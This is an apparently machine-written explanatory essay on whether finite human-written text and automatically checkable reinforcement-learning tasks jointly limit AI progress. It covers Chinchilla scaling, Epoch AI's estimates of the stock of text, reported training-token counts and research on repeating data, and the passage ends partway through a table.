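# Whether human-written text and automatically checkable tasks limit AI progress in the same way

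## What language models are trained on, and the claim that both supplies are finite

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text about 0.8 of an English word long. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. Developers set the parameters in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones.

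The first stage needs text, and the second needs tasks that a program can check. Some researchers argue that both supplies are finite and that the leading developers are close to exhausting them. If they are right, progress could slow even as spending on computers keeps rising.

### How a developer makes a model

Most leading developers don't disclose how they train their models, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models from start to finish. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. This stage took most of the compute and gave the model most of its knowledge. A middle stage continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens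 of more carefully chosen data, with much longer documents.

Next, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when not to answer). Each version acted in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions and finished with a round of imitation training on good examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar process. The company pretrained the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and finally trained a single model that learned from all of them.

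The K2-Horizon team used its own pipelines to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data, meaning text that a model or a program wrote. The number of tokens in a training run therefore does not measure how much human writing went into it.

The form of the second stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It rewards a model for answers that pass objective checks, whereas an older form rewards answers that people prefer. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) gives unit tests for code and known answers for mathematics as the typical checks. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt and a grader that checks whether the model met the objective, and the environment as the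 setting in which the model acts. In a common coding example, the environment holds a software repository with a failing test suite, the prompt is a request to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests.

Each complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the usual algorithms learn by comparing several rollouts of the same task. If two of eight rollouts pass, training makes the approach used in those two more likely and the approaches used in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A task is therefore useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. As a model improves, it starts to pass every attempt at tasks it used to learn from, so the worry about supply is about hard tasks in particular.

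The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation. The developer uses compute and a verifier to find good rollouts, then trains the model to predict them, much as it earlier predicted internet text. Pretraining is similar on this description, but its scarce input is text, whereas in RLVR the model writes the text and the scarce inputs are the prompt, the environment and a working grader.

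### Why more compute calls for more data

Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D). A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more tokens, or both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of evaluations.

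Chinchilla's figures work out at 20 tokens per parameter, which became the standard rule of thumb. The reasoning behind it starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the model's prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. If the exponents α and β are about equal, the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute comes at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values of about 0.35 for α and 2.85 for B/A, which produce the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

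Two things follow for the supply of text. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the tokens, so if budgets multiply every few years, the need for data multiplies too, though more slowly. And extra parameters are a poor substitute for extra data. In the formula the two terms simply add, so even an infinitely large model is left with the data term. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla constants that infinite parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss by a factor of only about ten. (With both exponents at 0.35 the factor is about seven.)

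Developers who expect many users now often train a smaller model on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 per parameter suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters in openly released models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio can differ greatly depending on whether it counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 670 per active parameter but only about 21 per parameter in total.

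Part of today's demand for text therefore comes from developers choosing to keep running costs down. A developer short of text could train a larger model on fewer tokens and pay more to serve it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for better data. The need for text still grows with compute, but both points make any forecast of that need less certain than the formula suggests.

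### Two meanings of "validation task"

People use "validation task" in two ways. It can mean a verifiable task, whose result a program can validate during training. RLVR trains models on these tasks. It can also mean a held-out task, which the developer keeps out of training in order to measure the model, as with a traditional validation set.

A task such as fixing a software bug that has a good test suite can be used either to train a model or to measure its skill. Barber and Denain list benchmarking alongside reinforcement learning among the main uses of the environments that developers buy. Training is much the larger use, and an employee of one environment start-up estimated that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 to 20 times. But once a developer has trained a model on a task, the task is no longer a reliable test, because a later success may reflect practice on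 it. The two uses therefore compete for good tasks. A developer without new verifiable tasks can't keep improving the model this way, while one without held-out tasks can keep training but may be unable to tell whether the model has improved.

### The shared-limit claim

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), the AI researcher Will DePue argues that text and tasks are running short at the same time. He asks what a data effort as ambitious as Stargate, the data-centre construction programme, would look like. He regards the internet as a one-time subsidy, decades of writing that people happened to digitise and developers could use for free. He writes, without deriving the figure, that about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist, and that new writing appears too slowly to meet the demands of scaling. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage for a while because it used gradable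 mathematics and coding tasks, which were also available online and which developers had not yet used. Now, he writes, "we're quickly running dry of hard tasks for RL as well."

His argument is an essay, not a proof, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each supply is finite. This holds for useful public text and for hard tasks with reliable graders.
2. Demand for each grows exponentially, because steady gains in capability take ever larger multiples of data.
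3. Neither supply has a cheap replacement. Methods that need less data may arrive, but progress on them is slow and unpredictable, and no method can recover knowledge that nobody recorded.
4. So data will limit progress.

DePue expects data to become expensive, with annual spending above $100 billion by 2030, but he does not expect training to stop. Companies, archives and governments hold a great deal of private data, and experts can write new tasks to order.

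The premises are also better supported for text than for tasks. For text, DePue can give a number for the stock, and the scaling laws relate demand to compute. For tasks, he gives no count of the hard ones that exist and no equivalent of the Chinchilla rule for how many a larger training run needs. The worry about scarce tasks is common enough that Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) devoted a survey to it, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*. Still, the second premise rests on recent experience and extrapolation when applied to tasks.

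Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that the training signal from checkable tasks can grow with compute and with the text already available, because a program that runs code or validates a formal proof needs no human labels and stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model becomes. *Golden Goose* (2026) notes that RLVR works only on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, and that a main source of these has been problems people wrote. Human experts have to design the programs that generate new problems, and these problems often call for the same patterns of reasoning as the human-written ones. The two accounts are compatible, since being able to check answers easily does not make it easy to invent worthwhile problems.

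*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) argues that limited data won't prevent a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each advance speeds up the next. Forethought defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so extrapolating that progress does not assume an ever-growing supply of data. The human brain is the usual evidence that large savings are possible. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. DePue knows that people learn from far less data but declines to plan around a method that nobody has found yet, while Forethought expects automated researchers to find one. They disagree more about the future of research than about how much data exists, and Forethought also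 thinks that data shortages will slow progress along the way.

### Three senses of "the same limit"

The claim that text and tasks face the same limit could mean that both are finite, that both come from one human-made source, or that both run short at about the same time. These are separate claims, and a small example with invented numbers shows that the first can be true without the other two.

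Suppose a developer has 300 trillion tokens of human text, and this year's model needs 30 trillion. The developer also has a program that generates logic puzzles, along with their answers, up to a fixed size. It can produce 10 million different puzzles, and this year's model needs 10,000. Let both needs double every year. After four years a model would need 480 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock of text. The puzzles last until the tenth year, when a model would need 10.24 million of them. Both supplies are finite, yet they run out six years apart, and the puzzles never came from the human archive. (A person wrote the generator, but only once.)

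Real tasks share a source with text to varying degrees. The early mathematics and coding tasks came largely from the same internet as the text, and a public code repository can supply both pretraining tokens and a bug for a model to fix. *Golden Goose* extends the overlap with a method for turning ordinary internet text, which has no checkable answer attached, into RLVR tasks. Other tasks don't come from existing text, such as new problems that developers pay experts to write. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a progression in which models first train on human-written tasks and people then supply less and less of what the learning process needs. In its account, human-made goals, data and tools remain even at the end of this progression, so the source of tasks would not be wholly separate from the source of text.

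The claim that both supplies limit progress at the same time has the weakest support of the three. In DePue's own account, text came under pressure first, and reinforcement learning relieved that pressure by opening a second supply. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* similarly describes pretraining as already saturating and RLVR as the attempt to revive progress. (Mechanize's business is building training environments, so it has an interest in that account.) Forethought makes the point most directly, saying that limited high-quality internet text was a reason to expect slower progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. If one supply could make up for a shortage of the other, the two were not both limiting progress at that point. They may yet do so if hard tasks run short before developers find a third source of improvement.

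DePue's conclusion would hold if both supplies were finite and costly to extend, even if they didn't share a source or run out at the same time. Those two conditions would still affect how developers could respond. A shortage of new human work could limit both stages at once if the supplies shared a source. If they also ran out together, developers could not rely on one stage for progress while they extended the supply for the other.

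### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out" can also describe different situations. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. The table gives an example of each for text and for tasks, taken or adapted from Forethought's own.

| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Text example | Task example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind already in the collection | More articles like those in Wikipedia | More coding environments at the present level of difficulty |
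| Quality | Data that teach the same skills at a higher level | Expert, step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems | Harder coding environments |
| Coverage | Data on knowledge or skills missing from the collection | Written guidance on operating the machines in a factory | Graded exercises in building a financial model in Excel, where earlier tasks covered only code |

Under this scheme, the two halves of DePue's claim describe different shortages. His 300 trillion tokens are a quantity, although the word "useful" implies some sorting by quality. His warning about tasks concerns hard ones, which Forethought counts under quality. A developer could own millions of coding tasks and still lack quality if the current model passes nearly all of them. DePue divides the problem into coverage and volume, and puts "more hard math tasks" under volume. Forethought's scheme seems more useful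 for tasks, because a model gains nothing from a large collection of easy tasks it can already do.

The two supplies differ most in which tasks they cover. People have written an enormous amount of fiction and commentary that models can learn to write from, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that no program can reliably verify open-ended writing. Its solution is to train a reward that recognises expert prose. Much office work is also hard to check automatically. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a gradable environment. Even a recording of a person doing the job well does not show whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse, which a grader has to judge.

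What counts as gradable changes over time. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in the interview transcript *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that the company applied methods developed for mathematics problems and coding competitions to messier, practical work. His account calls for some caution because he is describing his own employer's product.

Forethought thinks the limited quantity and quality of training data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. For automating AI research, it worries more about gaps in what the data covers, since there are few records of good research judgement and adding more of the already abundant code would not make up for that.

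## How much human-written text exists and when training would use it all

DePue's figure of 300 trillion tokens matches the best-known estimate of the supply of useful public text, which comes from researchers at Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text the web holds and projected when a single training run would need all of it. The paper's current figures come from a 2024 revision. Developers can train each new model on the same text, so the forecast concerns when that collection can't get much bigger.

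### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. To estimate its size, they chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text and looked up how many results Google reported for each. For example, if a word appeared on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reported 2.5 billion results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates varied widely across the 100 words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depended on the search tool, because Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface used in the study.

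The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text (one byte stores one English letter), and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulating the whole range of each input instead of multiplying central values. The paper also estimates several other stocks, none yet adjusted for quality.

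| Stock | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 | A free archive with about 75 billion distinct page addresses |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 | Google's index |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 | Text uploaded by all internet users over the years |
| Images | 300 | none given | About 30 tokens per image |
| Video | 1,350 | none given | About 30 tokens per second |

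Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl. The whole-web figure also includes social media and other platforms that search engines mostly can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues calculated it by estimating that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then adding uploads from earlier years, which they estimated by scaling by the number of people online.

That yearly flow is much larger than the growth of the indexed web. Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. The paper estimates growth of 0% to 10% a year, which would add at most about 50 trillion raw tokens annually. Most new writing seems to end up on closed platforms or to disappear.

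The image and video figures are much rougher than the text figures. The value of 30 tokens per image is a midpoint between estimates of about three and several hundred. The video total also seems to contain an error. The listed inputs (500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, for ten years) give about 280 trillion tokens for YouTube, but the stated figure is 100 trillion. Correcting this would roughly triple the total for video.

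### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text is too low in quality to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. In one of those experiments, the best model was trained on about a tenth of the original crawl.

They then raised their estimate to account for repetition, because a model can learn something from reading the same text again. Based on the experiments they relied on, the maximum gain from repetition is between 3 and 15 times the original dataset. They capped the gain at 5 times, since a gain of 15 would take far more passes over the data than developers normally make.

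*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a summary on Epoch AI's website, estimates the effective stock after both adjustments at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and tripling that to account for repetition gives about 300 trillion.

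So the stock of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. If DePue took his figure from this estimate, about two thirds of it comes from counting repeated training on the same text.

The caption to the paper's main figure gives around 400 trillion tokens rather than 300 trillion because it refers to the stock in 2028, when the authors expect demand to catch up, and not to the stock when the paper appeared. At 5% growth a year, 300 trillion becomes about 365 trillion in four years, and at 7.5% it becomes 400 trillion.

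### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. For the first, they fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, which had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). The largest datasets in early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

The other projection starts from compute. If training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then a compute budget C calls for this many tokens:

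D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 410 trillion tokens, almost exactly the stock that the paper projects for 2028. The paper projects that training runs will grow at the historical rate until about 2030 and then more slowly, because its authors doubt that spending on computers can keep growing so fast.

Combining the two gave a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The median is easy to check by hand. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and multiplying by 2.4 each year gives 24 trillion, 58 trillion, 138 trillion and then 332 trillion in mid-2028. In general, the number of years until a dataset of size D reaches a stock of size S, with yearly growth factor g, is:

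t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

For 300 trillion tokens this gives 3.9 years, or spring 2028. (Letting the stock itself grow by 5% a year adds about three months.)

On a later page, Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, demand rises from 10 trillion tokens to 37, 137 and then 507 trillion, passing 300 trillion early in 2027. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 90% interval for the stock.

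| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Early 2027 | Spring 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Spring 2028 | Early 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Autumn 2029 | Start of 2028 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date by less than three years, because the demand for training data grows exponentially. The forecast is therefore more robust than the very wide estimates of the stock would suggest. But a change in the growth rate can make it wrong, and if datasets stopped growing, they would never reach the size of the stock.

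The slower rate fits the recent record better. In Epoch AI's table, the largest language dataset with a reported size grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, from about 0.37 trillion tokens for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025.

The forecast also assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the stock sooner. At the same compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 5 takes about 2.2 times (√5) as much text. That is nearly a year's growth in the amount of training text, so Villalobos and colleagues' date moves from 2028 to 2027. Raising the ratio by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and would have brought the date forward to 2025.

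### Why the first forecast came too early

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that models would use all high-quality text by 2024, according to its authors' later summary, though Fortune (2024) gives the predicted date as 2026. That version treated high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web text and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens.

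Two findings then changed the estimate. The first was that filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which increased the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. The second was that models could be trained on the same data several times without much loss, which added a further factor of 2 to 5. Together these make the stock 10 to 25 times larger. If the amount of text used in training grows 2.4 times a year, the larger stock delays the date when training would use it all by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the shift from 2024 to 2028.

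Demand grew about as fast as the first version implied. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, more than the paper had counted as high-quality text in the whole world. Datasets kept growing because researchers learned to use text they had previously dismissed as unusable. Better filtering could enlarge the usable stock again, but not beyond the raw text available. The 300 trillion figure also already includes some of the gain from filtering and repetition.

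### What developers have reported

Several developers now publish how many tokens they use in pretraining. In the table below, the figures for Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5 come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from the developers' own documents: *Kimi K2* (2025), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5*, *DeepSeek-V4* and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens (trillions) |
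|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | 30, including images |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 2025 | 23 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 2026 | 30, of which 3 in a stage with images and audio |
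| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | 2026 | 48, of which 22 in a stage with images and audio |

The largest reported datasets doubled between late 2024 and spring 2025, putting them ahead of the forecast, but they have hardly grown since. Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens is the largest figure in this table, but only 26 trillion of those came from the text-only stage. If datasets had grown 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens, they would have reached 58 trillion by mid-2026. At 3.7 times a year, they would have reached 137 trillion. If growth resumed at 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, demand would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028.

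One possible reason for the pause is that open developers have nearly used up the text they can easily get. Keeping 20% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens leaves 26 trillion, which is close to many of the figures in the table. But developers also use books, papers and code from elsewhere, and keeping 40% of Common Crawl would leave 52 trillion. They may just as well have lacked the compute for longer runs or preferred a smaller collection of better text. Token counts alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether a shortage has slowed progress.

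These counts are also hard to compare directly. *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can pack several words into one token. Any of the other tokenizers its developers compared would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. The counts also include synthetic text, which could make up nearly half of the 22 trillion tokens that the four smaller *K2-Horizon* models share.

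Our World in Data (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, explains that dataset size counts each distinct piece of data once, however often the model sees it. Developers tend to report how many tokens the model processed, so a developer that trained on its data four times would report a number four times larger than its dataset. For DeepSeek-V4 the two numbers are nearly equal, with a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and a training run of 33 trillion.

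The companies with the most compute disclose the least about their training data. OpenAI did not report a dataset size for GPT-4, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2025, has no entries for Gemini models or Anthropic's Claude models.

Outside estimates of these companies' training data vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 from its likely compute, but Epoch AI's table lists 4.9 trillion. Repetition could explain part of the gap. The same table gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day. A sixfold gap between two closely related models suggests that these figures are estimates from compute, so the 150 trillion is weak evidence that anyone has trained on half the effective stock.

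Companies may also be disclosing less than they used to. Alibaba's 36 trillion for Qwen3 is the largest text figure in the table, but *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that the usual preprint server had no technical report for the newer Qwen3.8 models as of November 2026. Outsiders therefore can't say how close the leading American companies' training runs are to the limit.

### Text that developers can't use, and text outside the estimate

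An estimate of how much text is on the web doesn't measure how much of it developers have permission to use. In December 2024, Nicola Jones reported in Nature that Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues had audited three widely used web datasets. They found that in the datasets' best and most-used sources, the share of text from sites that forbid crawlers (programs that copy web pages) rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

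If the whole effective stock shrank by that much, from 300 trillion tokens to between 200 trillion and 240 trillion, the date given by the formula above would be only three to six months earlier. The loss could matter more than this suggests, because the restrictions affect some of the best text. They also affect new developers more than established ones, since a block doesn't delete copies that a company has already made.

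Publishers have also gone to court to seek payment for the use of their work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. AI companies argue that a model may learn from online text as a person does, and that this is fair use under copyright law. A ruling or settlement in the publishers' favour would raise the price of text more than it would reduce the amount available. Longpre expects paid deals to hurt academics most, because they have the least money.

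Some training text is already licensed. In a transparency document for its V4 models, DeepSeek lists public internet data and licensed third-party data as its two pretraining sources. The Decoder points out that DeepSeek's technical report doesn't name the datasets or the licensors, so outsiders can't tell how much text the licences add.

Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and other closed platforms hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Adding all of this to the upper estimate for the indexed web would give about 3 quadrillion raw tokens and delay full use of the stock by about a year and a half. They doubt that any developer could get most of it. Users wrote these messages without expecting a company to train on them, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and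 rival companies own the platforms. As Villalobos told Nature, even ten times as much text would buy only about three years. (The formula gives 2.6.)

These totals exclude text that nobody has put online, such as unscanned books and paper archives, and text that developers might pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That cost rules out paid writing as a general source of pretraining text, although paying for small amounts of specialist material can make sense.

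Machine-written text makes it harder to measure how much text people have written. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is between 9% and 25% of what Villalobos and colleagues estimate people upload each year. Much of it presumably stayed in private chats, but as more machine-written text reaches public pages, the size of a search index becomes a less accurate measure of how much people have written.

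DeepSeek filters out web pages that look mass-produced or built from templates. It does this to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Such a filter can catch bulk spam, but a single well-written article by a model would be harder to spot. Developers can therefore most safely treat text as human-written if it dates from before chatbots became common.

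### Smaller stocks in other languages

The amount of text available differs greatly between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. Applying that share to the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens gives less than 7 trillion raw tokens of Chinese. Keeping a fifth of those leaves about 1.3 trillion, a small fraction of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used.

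This calculation is rough because it assumes that Chinese pages hold as much text as other pages, and because surveys disagree about how much of the web is in each language. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of the English share ranging from 20% to 59%. If the true share were 20%, rather than the 45% in Common Crawl, they would have underestimated the size of the whole web by a factor of up to 2.25, and all the missing text would be in other languages.

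Chinese writing is also less scarce than Chinese web pages. Much of it is in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with other developers. Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training on their texts.

Developers whose languages have less text make up the shortage with English. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean developer trained a model on about 8.2 trillion tokens. English made up 73% of the planned mixture in the first stage and 90% in the last. A model can learn to write code or prove theorems from English text, so a shortage of Korean or Chinese text need not hold back those skills. The shortage is more likely to leave gaps in what the model knows about local law, business and culture.

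In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields that include manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. The plan is partly a response to gaps in what existing training data covers. Much of the knowledge in those fields may never have been on the public web in any language.

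## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

A developer who can't collect more text can still get more out of the text it has, most simply by training on it several times. It can also use far more compute to learn from each token, or have a model write new text based on the old. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a roughly threefold gain from repetition, so only gains beyond that would postpone the date when training uses the whole stock.

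### Repeating the same text

Most early large language models read each piece of training text once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion distinct tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model that read 178 billion distinct tokens once.

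They assumed that each further pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. This gives a formula for D′, the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3. R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the best fit to 182 of the training runs was about 15.4. For 4 and 40 passes, the formula gives:

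4 passes: 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7 times the distinct text

40 passes: 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−39/15.4)) ≈ 15.2 times the distinct text

Training on a text four times is worth 93% as much as training once on four times as much text. At forty passes, the figure falls to 38%, and the fortieth pass adds about 8% of what the same amount of new text would add. Even unlimited repetition could never be worth more than 16.4 times the original text.

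The formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition. This can happen when a model overfits, meaning it memorizes the particular text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs and excluded those outliers from the fit. Their result for four passes has held up fairly well since, but their result for forty has not.

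Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that each additional pass did more damage than the last, especially in larger models. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. They then trained the models that the 2023 formula and the new formula recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and the same compute. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and 7 passes. The most detailed version of the new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and that model made better predictions.

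Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that training on a token a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as training on a new one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Five passes are therefore worth 3 times as much as one (1 + 4 × ½), and ten are worth 5.5 times as much. These figures are close to the threefold gain that Epoch AI estimated and the fivefold cap that Villalobos and colleagues placed on that gain.

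Heavy repetition looked much worse. With 1 billion distinct tokens, a model of 2 billion parameters did best after about 4 passes, and 32 passes left it worse than a single pass. But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual level cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

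Repetition also does more harm with some kinds of text than with others. In Chai and Xiong's tests, a small model ended well short of its best result after 16 passes over code, but not after 16 passes over books. Repeating each portion many times in a row, rather than going through the whole collection before starting again, also raised the loss sharply.

Researchers still disagree about how the value of repeated text changes at larger scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that it falls as training grows, whereas Chai and Xiong find that repeated text keeps more of its value when there are more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference partly to method, because they measured the value of repetition against real training runs while the other study inferred it from a fitted formula. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models.

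### Spending more compute on each token

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was the best model they could get with the usual weight decay by adjusting the model's size and the number of passes over the text. Past a certain point, a larger model or more passes gave worse results.

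They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level, and larger models started to do better again. Next they tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models. Averaging cancels errors that differ by chance between models but can't remove errors that all the models share, a limit that *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives mathematically.

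The table shows how many times more text the baseline would need to match each method. The limits are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, for ensembles, to infinitely many models.

| Method | Best gain from models they trained | Estimated gain at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
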